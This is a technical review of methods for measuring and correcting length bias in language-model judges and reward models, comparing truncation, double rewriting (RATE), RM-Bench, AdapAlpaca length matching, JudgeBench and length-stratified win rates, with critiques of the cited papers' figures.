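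This does not show that truncation corrects length bias. Qi and colleagues cut every answer by the same proportion, so answers of 400 and 200 tokens become 160 and 80, and one is still twice as long as the other. The average also hides large changes. With the first 40% of each answer, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, but accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. (With a second dataset, chat accuracy rose slightly.)

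### Rewriting an answer

A language model can shorten an answer without losing its conclusion, or lengthen it without obvious filler. The judge then scores both versions. The difference in scores isolates the effect of length only if the versions match in everything else the judge responds to, including facts, tone, formatting and spelling.

Rewriting an answer to a different length rarely changes only its length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a ten-word sentence says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version, at 41 words, also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and describes stronger muscles as "muscular fortification through resistance training". A judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to its length, its practical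 advice or its technical vocabulary.

Human editors can control such changes more closely, but the work is slow. *OffsetBias* (2024) used hand-edited answers in a set of 80 test examples covering six biases. For tests of biases other than length, it kept the longer answer under twice the length of the shorter, because its own judge model had shown a strong length effect only above that ratio. If other judges behaved the same way, rewritten answers would not need to match exactly in length.

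### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) to cancel some of the rewriter's side effects. The method rewrites an answer, rewrites the result back toward the original length, and compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

Let R be the score, L an instruction to make an answer longer, and S an instruction to make it shorter. For an answer *y* that starts out short, the estimated effect of length is

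R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))).

For an answer that starts out long, it is

R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)).

RATE averages these differences over many answers.

An experiment with spelling mistakes shows why the second rewrite helps. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. In one case, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, as expected for the first letter of a review.

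The same correction can matter for length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen explanations from the ELI5 dataset, with reward-model scores between about 0.08 and 0.17. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher five times, and its average advantage across all eight is 0.002. Most of the apparent length effect disappears, though eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

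Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- **The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.
- **The side effects add to the score independently.** Correct spelling must be worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter tends to add detail when it lengthens an answer and remove detail when it shortens one, so a second rewrite does not cancel the change in detail. The estimate then includes the value of the added detail.

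The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original length. One of the eight examples is a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives. GPT-4o lengthened it by adding explanations, and its shortened version still contains an explanation that the original lacked. If this happens often, the two rewrites differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do, and RATE's smaller estimates partly reflect this smaller difference.

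RATE passed a test where the right answer was roughly known. Reber and colleagues applied it to a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, whose output should hardly depend on length. They selected samples in which positive reviews were increasingly likely to be long. A plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing length effect, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

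On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller length effects than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may come mainly from comparing different answers, since the longer ones may also be better. They also found that a reward model from the OffsetBias project, trained to resist length and other biases, was a smaller improvement on an earlier model, FsfairX, than the plain comparison indicated.

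Bharadwaj and colleagues added human verdicts to the method. They rewrote answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions twice and asked three people to judge each pair. The models they tested preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, their three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness. People see the same added detail as the judges, so a gap between their verdicts is harder to explain by the extra information in the longer answer.

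### A concise right answer against a detailed wrong one

Rewriting can also show whether a preference for length leads to wrong choices. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test for reward models that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. Its construction has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a detailed right answer with headings, lists and bold text.
2. For chat questions, GPT-4o inserts a factual error to make a wrong answer, and people check both versions. For maths and code, the researchers sample several answers and keep one that passes an automatic check and one that fails. (Safety questions follow a different procedure.)
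3. GPT-4o removes the formatting from both answers without changing their content.
4. GPT-4o summarises the plain versions to make concise ones.

In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates quantum entanglement. The concise version of each answer is one sentence, and the two differ by a single word.

Each question has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles, which gives nine pairings. The right answer is more elaborate in the three Easy pairings, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy on all three groups, while one that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

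The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two rows come from Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX 8B | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
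| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average in 2024 but did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

FsfairX is one of the reward models for which RATE found a much smaller length effect than the plain comparison did. Yet on RM-Bench's chat questions, it scored the right answer higher in 93.3% of Easy pairs and only 18.6% of Hard ones. This gap is compatible with RATE's finding because RM-Bench changes more than length. Two of its three Hard pairings also give the wrong answer more formatting. The length differences are also extreme, with concise right answers to chat questions averaging 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones in plain text averaging 406. A summary that short omits most of the content, so the choice is between an answer with one error and an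 answer missing a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues had people check whether the chat answers were correct, but did not ask which answers they preferred.

The code questions suggest that keeping the longer answer under twice the length of the shorter one may not be enough. In the Hard pairings for these questions, the average lengths differ by less than a third, but Skywork-Reward chose correctly only 30.7% of the time. Formatting and missing explanations probably account for much of this low accuracy.

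According to Wang and colleagues, newer reward models trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs resist length and formatting bias best on RM-Bench. The researchers instead kept an existing training set and changed how much each pair counted, aiming to raise accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs and lower it on the Easy ones. The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs fell from 45.2 to 17.0 points, while accuracy on Normal pairs hardly changed. The reward model therefore became less sensitive to style without getting better at recognising right answers. The lower accuracy on Easy pairs is not necessarily a drawback, since the model may have chosen some of the right answers there for their style. However, they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, and accuracy on another benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

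These figures are for reward models. A language model prompted to compare two answers may behave differently, but the same nine pairings would work for it too.

### Why rewritten answers make poor scores

Rewriting is practical for measuring a judge's bias. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60, and the evaluator can discard the rewritten texts. But a leaderboard that used rewriting as a correction would have to score those texts, which are partly the rewriter's work. In the typo example, the two-point gain came from GPT-4o rather than the reviewer.

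Putting every model's answers through the same rewriter still distorts the comparison. If the rewriter corrects mistakes, a model that makes many of them gains more than a more accurate model does, so the gap between the two shrinks. The rewriter also evens out differences in clarity and organisation that a user of the original models would notice. An evaluator who only wants to compare the facts in two answers might accept that loss, but a win rate is supposed to describe the answers the models actually give.

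## What changes when each answer is compared with one of similar length?

Unlike cutting or rewriting, length matching leaves the tested model's answer unchanged and compares it with a reference answer of similar length. The judge chooses between the two directly, so no formula has to predict which it would have preferred if their lengths had been similar.

Hu and colleagues argue that AdapAlpaca, their version of this method, is more reliable than regression adjustment. Their matched win rates come very close to human ones. However, they compare the two methods with different human win rates, and their reference answers do not seem equally good at every length.

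### How AdapAlpaca picks a reference

1. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 writes five reference answers. The prompt tells it to stay within 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 or 800–1,000 words.
2. The tested model answers the instruction in its usual way.
3. The evaluator counts the words in that answer and takes the reference from the same band.
4. GPT-4 judges the pair, as in AlpacaEval.

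An answer of 250 words therefore meets the reference written for 200 to 400 words. AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers average 364 words.

In one example, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a tested answer of over 575 words to AlpacaEval's much shorter baseline answer, while people preferred the short one. When the long answer was compared with a reference of similar length, GPT-4 and people agreed. Hu and colleagues present this as a success, but the matched comparison no longer tests whether such a simple question needed 575 words, so it removes people's objection along with the judge's error.

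### Does length work through information?

AdapAlpaca is based on Hu and colleagues' assumption that the quality a judge sees in an answer is proportional to the sum of its desirability and its information mass. They measure information mass as conditional entropy, roughly how much the answer contains that the question does not already determine. Average information mass grows with length, from 0.506 for references in the shortest band to 0.635 for those in the longest. Hu and colleagues conclude that length raises win rates mainly by adding information.

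The tests with detailed and concise answers change length and information together, so they cannot show which of the two the judge responded to. The test with repeated answers separates them, but the result depends on the judge. Repeated answers won far more often with the small model Llama 3 8B as judge than with GPT-4, so a weak judge seems to reward length directly.

If the theory is right for stronger judges, matching removes credit for useful information as well as for padding, just as regression adjustment does.

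### The comparison with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 25 raters who worked in the tech industry or research and knew language models well. They split the 805 pairs into eight parts and gave each part to five raters. The answers came from three models under three prompts: one for a concise answer, one for a detailed answer, and an "enhanced" prompt for a detailed answer that is also relevant and logical. All figures are win rates in percent.

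| Model and prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, plain | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.67 | 11.10 | 25.73 | 7.24 | 6.10 |
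| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.12 | 50.80 | 38.62 | 41.99 | 42.98 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.48 | 56.50 | 42.59 | 51.63 | 50.89 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.24 | 13.20 | 31.03 | 8.56 | 7.40 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.52 | 42.70 | 38.50 | 39.97 | 38.92 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.61 | 48.87 | 40.62 | 43.18 | 44.01 |

For GPT-4's answers, the length-controlled win rate differs from the human figure by 24.35, 7.48 and 17.33 points, while the matched win rate differs from its human figure by 1.12, 0.66 and 1.07. (The paper reports the second matched difference as 0.78, which is inconsistent with its own win rates, and gives the third the wrong sign. The average matched difference is 0.95 points, not the reported 0.99.) The other two models show the same pattern, and no matched win rate differs from its human figure by more than 1.16 points.

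These small gaps are a little surprising. If a judge disagreed with people on a fifth of the 805 pairs, with no overall tendency in either direction, chance alone would put its win rate more than 1.2 points from theirs about 45% of the time. Win rates can also be close because a judge's errors cancel out, and Hu and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the raters agreed on individual pairs.

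### Is the comparison fair to regression?

Hu and colleagues argue that matching prevents length bias, while regression tries to remove it after it has affected the verdicts. They also argue that adjusting afterward is unreliable because length strongly affects what people prefer. But if people's preference for longer answers should count, that is an objection to matching as well as to regression.

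The length-controlled win rate is an estimate for equally long answers, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) notes, while the human figure beside it describes answers at their actual lengths. People chose GPT-4's concise answers only 10.81% of the time, probably in part because those answers left out things they wanted. Regression is designed to remove that disadvantage, so the two figures should differ even if both are accurate.

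Closeness to this human figure is the wrong test of a length correction, because the plain win rate is closer to it than the length-controlled rate in all nine rows. By that test, making no correction would be best. Matching would also do poorly, since its win rate for GPT-4's concise answers is almost 18 points above the human figure. Matching looks accurate because Hu and colleagues compare it with human verdicts on a different set of pairs, the ones with matched references.

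The next table compares all three methods with both human figures. It gives the average absolute difference over the nine rows, in percentage points.

| Judge's win rate | People, usual baseline | People, matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Length-controlled | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Matched | 5.6 | 1.0 |

The second column is closer to what regression is meant to estimate, and regression's average miss falls there from 13.6 to 8.3 points. This comparison still favours matching, because only the matched win rate comes from the same pairs that the people saw.

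More than half of regression's remaining error comes from the concise answers of Llama and Qwen, whose win rates it puts 18 and 22 points too high. On the other seven rows it misses by 4.8 points on average, against 8.1 for the plain win rate. Regression may overcorrect for very short answers. But the judge's win rates for these two rows also fell under matching, from 11.10% to 6.10% and from 13.20% to 7.40%, although the answers faced shorter opponents that should have been easier to beat. Hu and colleagues do not explain the drop.

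A fair test would compare the length-controlled and matched win rates with the same human win rate. People would judge pairs in which the tested answer and the reference differ in length by at most, say, 5%, with every reference coming from the same model. The evaluator would then calculate the length-controlled win rate against that model's ordinary answers, and the matched win rate from questions the people had not judged. Whichever was closer to the human win rate would be the better estimate of preference at equal length.

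Hu and colleagues published the paper in November 2025, but they used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to write the references and judge the answers. Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the last two generations of models, so matching may have less to correct now.

### Differences left within a band

Two answers in the same band can still differ greatly in length. In the lowest band, a 30-word answer can be compared with a 180-word reference. In the highest band, neither answer can be more than 25% longer than the other.

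Proportional differences in length seem to matter. The judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the longer answer 0.2 points less often than people did when the two answers differed by less than 25% in length, and 9.1 points more often when one was at least twice as long as the other. Content also varies with length in these pairs, so length may not be the whole cause. The result still supports close matching and suggests the lowest band is too wide.

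GPT-4's concise answers support the same conclusion. They were compared with references by the same model in the same length band, so one would expect a win rate near 50%. The judge gave them 28%, and people gave them 30%. Since people agreed with the judge, the concise answers were probably worse for the reader, most likely because they were much shorter than the references, which average 146 words in that band.

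The boundaries cause trouble too. The table shows how the references in each band did against AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers.

| Band, in words | Average length | Plain win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.73 | 43.81 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.34 | 47.40 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.58 | 50.97 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.20 | 54.31 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 66.98 | 36.24 |

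An answer of 190 words is compared with references that average 146 words, while an answer of 210 words is compared with references that average 355 words and are much harder to beat. A developer could exploit this by making a model stop just short of 200 words.

Bands that widen in proportion to length would leave smaller differences in length. If each band's upper limit were 25% above its lower one, covering 50 to 1,000 words would take 14 bands and 11,270 references instead of 4,025. The evaluator could use the same references for every tested model, and each answer would still need only one comparison. But the evaluator would have to generate a new set whenever a newer model replaced GPT-4 as the baseline.

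### Are references written to order equally good?

Matching assumes that references in different length bands are equally good, apart from their length. Otherwise, a model's score depends partly on which band its answers fall into. If the references were equally good, their length-controlled win rates should all be close to 50%. They range from 36.24% to 54.31%, so a 900-word answer seems to be compared with a much weaker reference than a 700-word answer does.

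The plain win rate also drops in the longest band, even though those references contain the most information by Hu and colleagues' measure. The researchers suggest that very long answers become less consistent. They also list as a limitation the assumption that changing an answer's length preserves its quality.

The length-controlled figures are uncertain here because nearly all the references in the longest band are much longer than the baseline answers, which leaves the regression few pairs of similar length to fit. The evidence also comes from the metric AdapAlpaca is meant to replace, which is slightly awkward, although Hu and colleagues use that metric in their appendix and write that it greatly reduces length bias.

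*JudgmentBench* (2026) also warns that generating and selecting answers to meet a word count may change their quality as well as their length. Its researchers replaced the shorter answer in a pair with a newly generated one that was longer than its opponent, then asked people to judge the pair again. They used the first complete answer that met this condition and was within 5% of the requested length.

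### How much of a training gain comes from length?

Training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO) tends to make its answers longer, so part of the rise in win rate may come from length bias. Hu and colleagues tested this on TÜLU 2, a family of openly available models, before and after DPO. Win rates are in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Average words | Plain win rate | Plain gain | Matched win rate | Matched gain | Share of gain left |
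|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 | 79% |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 | 84% |

Most of the gain remains after matching at every size, which suggests that DPO did more than make the answers longer. The exact shares are much less certain, because matching removes 1.4 to 1.5 points each time, or about 11 or 12 of 805 questions, and Hu and colleagues give no margins of error.

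How much of the gain remains after matching also depends on the scale. Matching gives these models easier opponents, which raises their win rates even before DPO. At such low win rates, the same improvement adds more percentage points against an easier opponent. On the log-odds scale that regression adjustment uses, only 53%, 56% and 67% of the gain remains.

The band boundary may have the opposite effect. DPO raised the average answer length from around 200 words to around 275, which moved many answers into the second band, where the average reference is about 210 words longer than in the first. For those answers, the reference length increased much more than the answer length, so matching may have removed some of the gain that came from better answers.

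### Matching without written references

Researchers can also match lengths when they collect answers for a test set. JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), tests whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones on 350 hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each candidate question several times, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, the answers tend to be similar in style and length.

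The correct answers average 562.29 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.16. Tan and colleagues call this difference negligible and conclude that the design effectively mitigates length bias. But the averages can be equal even when the two answers in each pair differ greatly in length. If one pair has a correct answer of 300 tokens and an incorrect answer of 900, and the next pair reverses those lengths, both averages are 600 even though neither pair is matched.

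Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, sorted the 350 pairs by word count. The two answers are within about 15% of each other in length in only 169 pairs, though they differ by more than a factor of two in just nine. In the 181 pairs outside the 15% range, the correct answer is the longer one 49.7% of the time.

JudgeBench is therefore balanced for length across pairs, but the two answers in a pair are not matched for length. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score about 50%, so a preference for length cannot raise a judge's score. That preference can still cause wrong verdicts on individual pairs and lower the score of a judge that would otherwise recognise the correct answer.

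JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, chose correctly in 78.6% of all pairs, against 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On the 169 pairs of similar length, JEV scored 75.1% and GPT-6 Astra 94.1%. The gap is wider on these pairs, where length can hardly matter, so a preference for long answers does not explain JEV's errors.

Sampling both answers from one model works for testing a judge, but it cannot show which of two models is better. To compare two models without references of matching length, an evaluator can keep only the pairs that happen to be similar in length, but this may leave very few. In a sample of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models, Li, Miao and colleagues found 365 pairs with lengths within about 15% of each other and 760 with lengths that differed by more than a factor of two.

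*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a study of models adapted to different tastes, compared a "Librarian" model with a "Literary" one, using only pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 10%. A judge that shared the Librarian model's taste preferred its answer in 54 of 55 comparisons, while a judge with the Literary model's taste did so in 5 of 49. A difference that large is clear even in a small sample, but most differences between chatbots are much smaller. The researchers caution that this selection does not identify a causal effect with length removed. The questions that a wordy model answers briefly may be unusual, and its win rate on them may not hold for the rest.

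## What does splitting the results by length achieve?

Stratification groups the verdicts by length difference and averages the groups' win rates. This uses almost all the verdicts, whereas keeping only response pairs of similar length can leave too few verdicts to compare two models.

Stratification reduces gameability about two thirds as much as regression adjustment does, but it is much easier to exploit. It works better for diagnosing how a judge treats long and short answers than for correcting length bias.

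### The length-balanced win rate

The simplest version has two groups. Viet Hoang Tran Duong proposed it for AlpacaEval in 2024. Let W₁ be the tested model's win rate on the questions where its answer is longer than the baseline answer, and W₂ its win rate where its answer is shorter. Then

length-balanced win rate = (W₁ + W₂) / 2.

The plain win rate instead gives each group a weight equal to its share of the questions. If the tested answer is longer on a share *p* of them,

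plain win rate = p · W₁ + (1 − p) · W₂.

Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 644 of 805 questions (80%) and wins 60% of those, but wins only 35% of the other 161. Its plain win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%, and its length-balanced win rate is 47.5%. Subtracting one formula from the other shows the size of the correction:

plain − balanced = (p − ½)(W₁ − W₂).

Here the correction is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. It is zero if the model writes the longer answer half the time, or if it wins equally often in both groups. For a judge that prefers shorter answers, W₁ − W₂ is negative and the correction changes sign, so the evaluator does not need to know the direction of the bias in advance.

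A regression can give nearly the same result as splitting by length. If every answer were longer or shorter than the baseline answer by the same amount, a logistic regression without the difficulty term or the penalty would average the two log-odds, +0.405 and −0.619, and give 47.3%. The two methods can diverge when length differences vary in size.

### Small groups and large errors

The balanced win rate gives half its weight to each group, even if one group is tiny. If we treat each verdict as a win or a loss, its standard error is

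½ · √[W₁(1 − W₁)/n₁ + W₂(1 − W₂)/n₂],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in the groups. In the example, this gives 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the plain win rate. But if the model writes the shorter answer on only 16 questions and the group win rates stay the same, the standard error rises to 6.0 points. The 95% margin is then about 12 points either way, too wide to separate most neighbouring models on a leaderboard. A single changed verdict among the 16 moves the score by 3.1 points, while it would move the plain win rate by 0.12.

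A regression works better because it also uses differences among the longer answers, such as between one that exceeds the baseline answer by 20 words and one that exceeds it by 300, but it requires an assumption about the shape of length's effect. If a model never writes the shorter answer, the balanced win rate is undefined. Asking the model for some shorter answers, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests for regression, would fill the empty group.

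### The test against regression

Dubois and colleagues compared the balanced win rate with their regression on AlpacaEval.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Gain from the truncation attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced win rate | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The regression is better on all three measures, but the difference in correlation is weak evidence. With 38 models, a change of 0.01 in the correlation corresponds to a change of about 91 in the sum of squared rank differences, roughly what one model nine or ten places out of position would contribute. The two methods differ far more clearly under the attack.

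The attack cuts most answers to a few characters, which left the model with a plain win rate of 3.7%. Balancing raised that by 40.8 points to about 44.5%, so a model that lost almost every comparison looked nearly as good as the baseline.

The two group win rates must add up to about 89%. The cut answers fill the group of shorter answers and lose almost every time, so nearly all of the 89% comes from the longer answers. Since the plain win rate is only 3.7%, at most about 34 of the 805 answers can have been in the longer group. These few answers had as much weight in the score as the hundreds of cut ones.

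Requiring a minimum group size would not stop the attack. Suppose a model wins 20% of the questions, and its developer finds out which ones. The developer can then make the winning answers slightly longer than the baseline's and all the others shorter. If the verdicts stay the same, the model wins all 161 questions in the longer group and none of the 644 in the shorter group, so its balanced win rate is 50%. Publishing both groups' win rates and sizes would at least make this kind of manipulation easy to spot.

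### Unequal differences within the groups

The balanced win rate accounts for which answer is longer, but not by how much. Suppose a tested model and the baseline are equally good, and each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the judge's log-odds of preferring an answer. The tested model's answer is 200 words longer on 80% of questions and 20 words shorter on the rest. The model then wins 64.6% of comparisons when its answer is longer and 48.5% when it is shorter. Its plain win rate is 61.4% and its balanced win rate is 56.5%, although the correct value is 50%. Balancing removes less than half of the error, because being 200 words longer raises the model's win rate much more than being 20 words shorter lowers it.

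The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favored longer answers more than people did only when the lengths differed substantially. An evaluator could therefore use four groups instead of two, separating slight differences from large ones in each direction. But a wordy model may have almost no answers that are much shorter than the baseline's, so the smallest group would be even smaller than with two groups.

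The effect of a given difference in length also varies between questions. For *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, then asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. For a travel blog about Hawaii and an email to a professor, GPT-4's preference rose smoothly with the difference in length. For a blog comparing smartphones, its verdicts varied widely when the difference was small. Saito and colleagues conclude that it is hard to correct verdicts afterwards without knowing how length affects preference for the particular prompt. This is also a problem for AlpacaEval's regression, which fits one length effect per model.

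### Different questions in each group

Each model determines the length of its own answers, so the questions in the two groups may differ in subject and difficulty. Suppose the model in the first example writes more than the baseline about history and less about arithmetic, and is worse at arithmetic. Its win rates of 60% and 35% could then reflect its abilities, with no length bias in the judge. In that case, the plain win rate of 55% would be correct, and balancing would introduce an error of 7.5 points.

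Balancing also changes how much each question counts. A question in the smaller group has four times the weight of one in the larger group when the groups have 644 and 161 questions, and 49 times the weight when they have 789 and 16. Because every model has its own split, two models on the same leaderboard are effectively scored on different mixtures of questions.

Regression can produce the same error, though AlpacaEval's difficulty term may reduce it. An evaluator who stratifies could split the questions by subject as well as length, but the groups would be even smaller. The evaluator could also ask the tested model for a longer and a shorter answer to every question. Both groups would then contain the same questions, but the answers would not be the ones the model normally gives.

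### Accuracy gaps by length

These problems matter less when the evaluator wants to find out whether a judge has a length bias, rather than correct a score. If the test pairs have known correct answers, the evaluator can use the accuracy gap, which is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is shorter.

Saito and colleagues proposed an equivalent measure in 2023, using people's preferences as the correct answers. They decided against requiring a judge to choose longer and shorter answers equally often because length, unlike a job applicant's race or gender, is a legitimate consideration. When the judges compared whole conversations, the gap was 32.8 points for GPT-4 and 42.8 for GPT-3.5.

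In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, which tests judges of answers to questions about images, the gap was 32.9 points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama 3.2 90B and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check that the gaps did not depend on a few pairs or on the group sizes, the researchers recalculated each one on 160 combinations of smaller and full samples and found fairly little variation.

They also split the same pairs by which answer was more informative. GPT-4o's gap was then 59.0 points. Next, they had a language model pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. The gap fell only to 44.6 points. Much of what looks like a preference for length in these judges may therefore be a preference for information, including wrong information. (The padding could itself have put the judge off the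 shorter answer, so the remaining gap may be somewhat too large.)

An accuracy gap based on human preferences can also exaggerate the bias. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge also does so in 60% of pairs, but independently of their choices. The judge is then right 60% of the time when people chose the longer answer and 40% of the time when they chose the shorter. The gap is 20 points, even though the judge chooses longer answers exactly as often as people do. Calculating the same gap for a second group of people would show how much of it comes from ordinary disagreement.

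Mikhailov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how often judges and people choose the longer answer on the same pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so 11.3 points more often than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.8 points more often. Splitting the results further shows differences that an average can hide. GPT-5 chose the longer answer 4.4 points less often than people in English but 12.4 points more often in Spanish, though the Spanish set has only 86 pairs. Across all the judges, the longer answer was chosen 6.5 points more often than by people when the question was which answer sounded more natural, and 1.4 points more often when it was which answer was more relevant. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

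### Curves instead of two groups

Saito and colleagues warn that a single gap can be close to zero even when a judge's accuracy depends strongly on the size of the length difference. They recommend publishing a plot as well.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) drew such a plot in *PARIKSHA*, using 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Three people and a GPT-4 judge compared each pair. The plot has one curve for the people and one for the judge, each showing how often the longer answer won at a given difference in word count. Both the people and the judge slightly preferred longer answers, and the preference at first grew with the difference. The judge chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people did so slightly more often. Removing the judge's whole preference for length would therefore have moved its verdicts away from people's.

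Above 100 words, the preference weakened. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers, which they capped at 300 words, often contained gibberish because the models were weak in these languages. A two-group split would average over this reversal. AlpacaEval's regression could not reproduce it either, because its length term levels off for large differences but never reverses direction.

Comparisons of judges with people give different results on other data. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people. An evaluator therefore needs to compare judges with people on the same kind of answers before deciding how much to correct.

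The measure calculated within each group also matters. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about computer code, checks its judges with both a regression and a split by length. The judges gave lower scores than people did, by an average of 4.85 points for answers under 100 words and 1.16 points for answers of 100 to 300 words. These averages show that the judges were harsher on short answers, although the difference may partly reflect which systems wrote them. The correlation between the judges' and people's scores was about 0.98 in both groups. It does not show the harsher scoring of short answers because correlation ignores a constant difference between two sets of scores.

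### Turning narrow wins into ties

A benchmark can also use the length difference to change individual verdicts. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this in a test built from 1,024 difficult requests by real chatbot users. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with those of three baseline models. The tested model receives +1 point if its answer is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse.

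A slight win or loss becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. A verdict of "much better" or "much worse" stands regardless of length. Lin and colleagues tested K at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, and with no limit, which turns the rule off. They chose 500, roughly 80 English words, because it gave the highest correlation with human ratings. Visitors to the leaderboard can set their own K.

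The rule made little difference to that correlation. Across 14 models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.973 to 0.976, while the rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974. Changes this small cannot establish that the rule reduces length bias, although Lin and colleagues take the choice of K = 500 as evidence that it does. They also point out that Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B ranked 33rd and 5th with answers of almost the same average length. This shows that quality matters to the judge, but comparing two models with equally long answers cannot show whether length matters as well.

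Unlike stratification, the rule works in only one direction. It cancels narrow wins for much longer answers but not for much shorter ones. The table shows the longer answer's average reward for pairs of equally good answers that differ by 600 characters, assuming every verdict is narrow. This average should be zero.

| Share of verdicts for the longer answer | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
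| 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 75% | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| 100% | +0.50 | 0 |

With an unbiased judge, the rule creates a bias toward shorter answers. It brings the reward closer to zero only if the judge picks the longer answer in more than two thirds of these narrow verdicts. The rule can also fail to correct a length bias so strong that the judge calls the longer answer much better.

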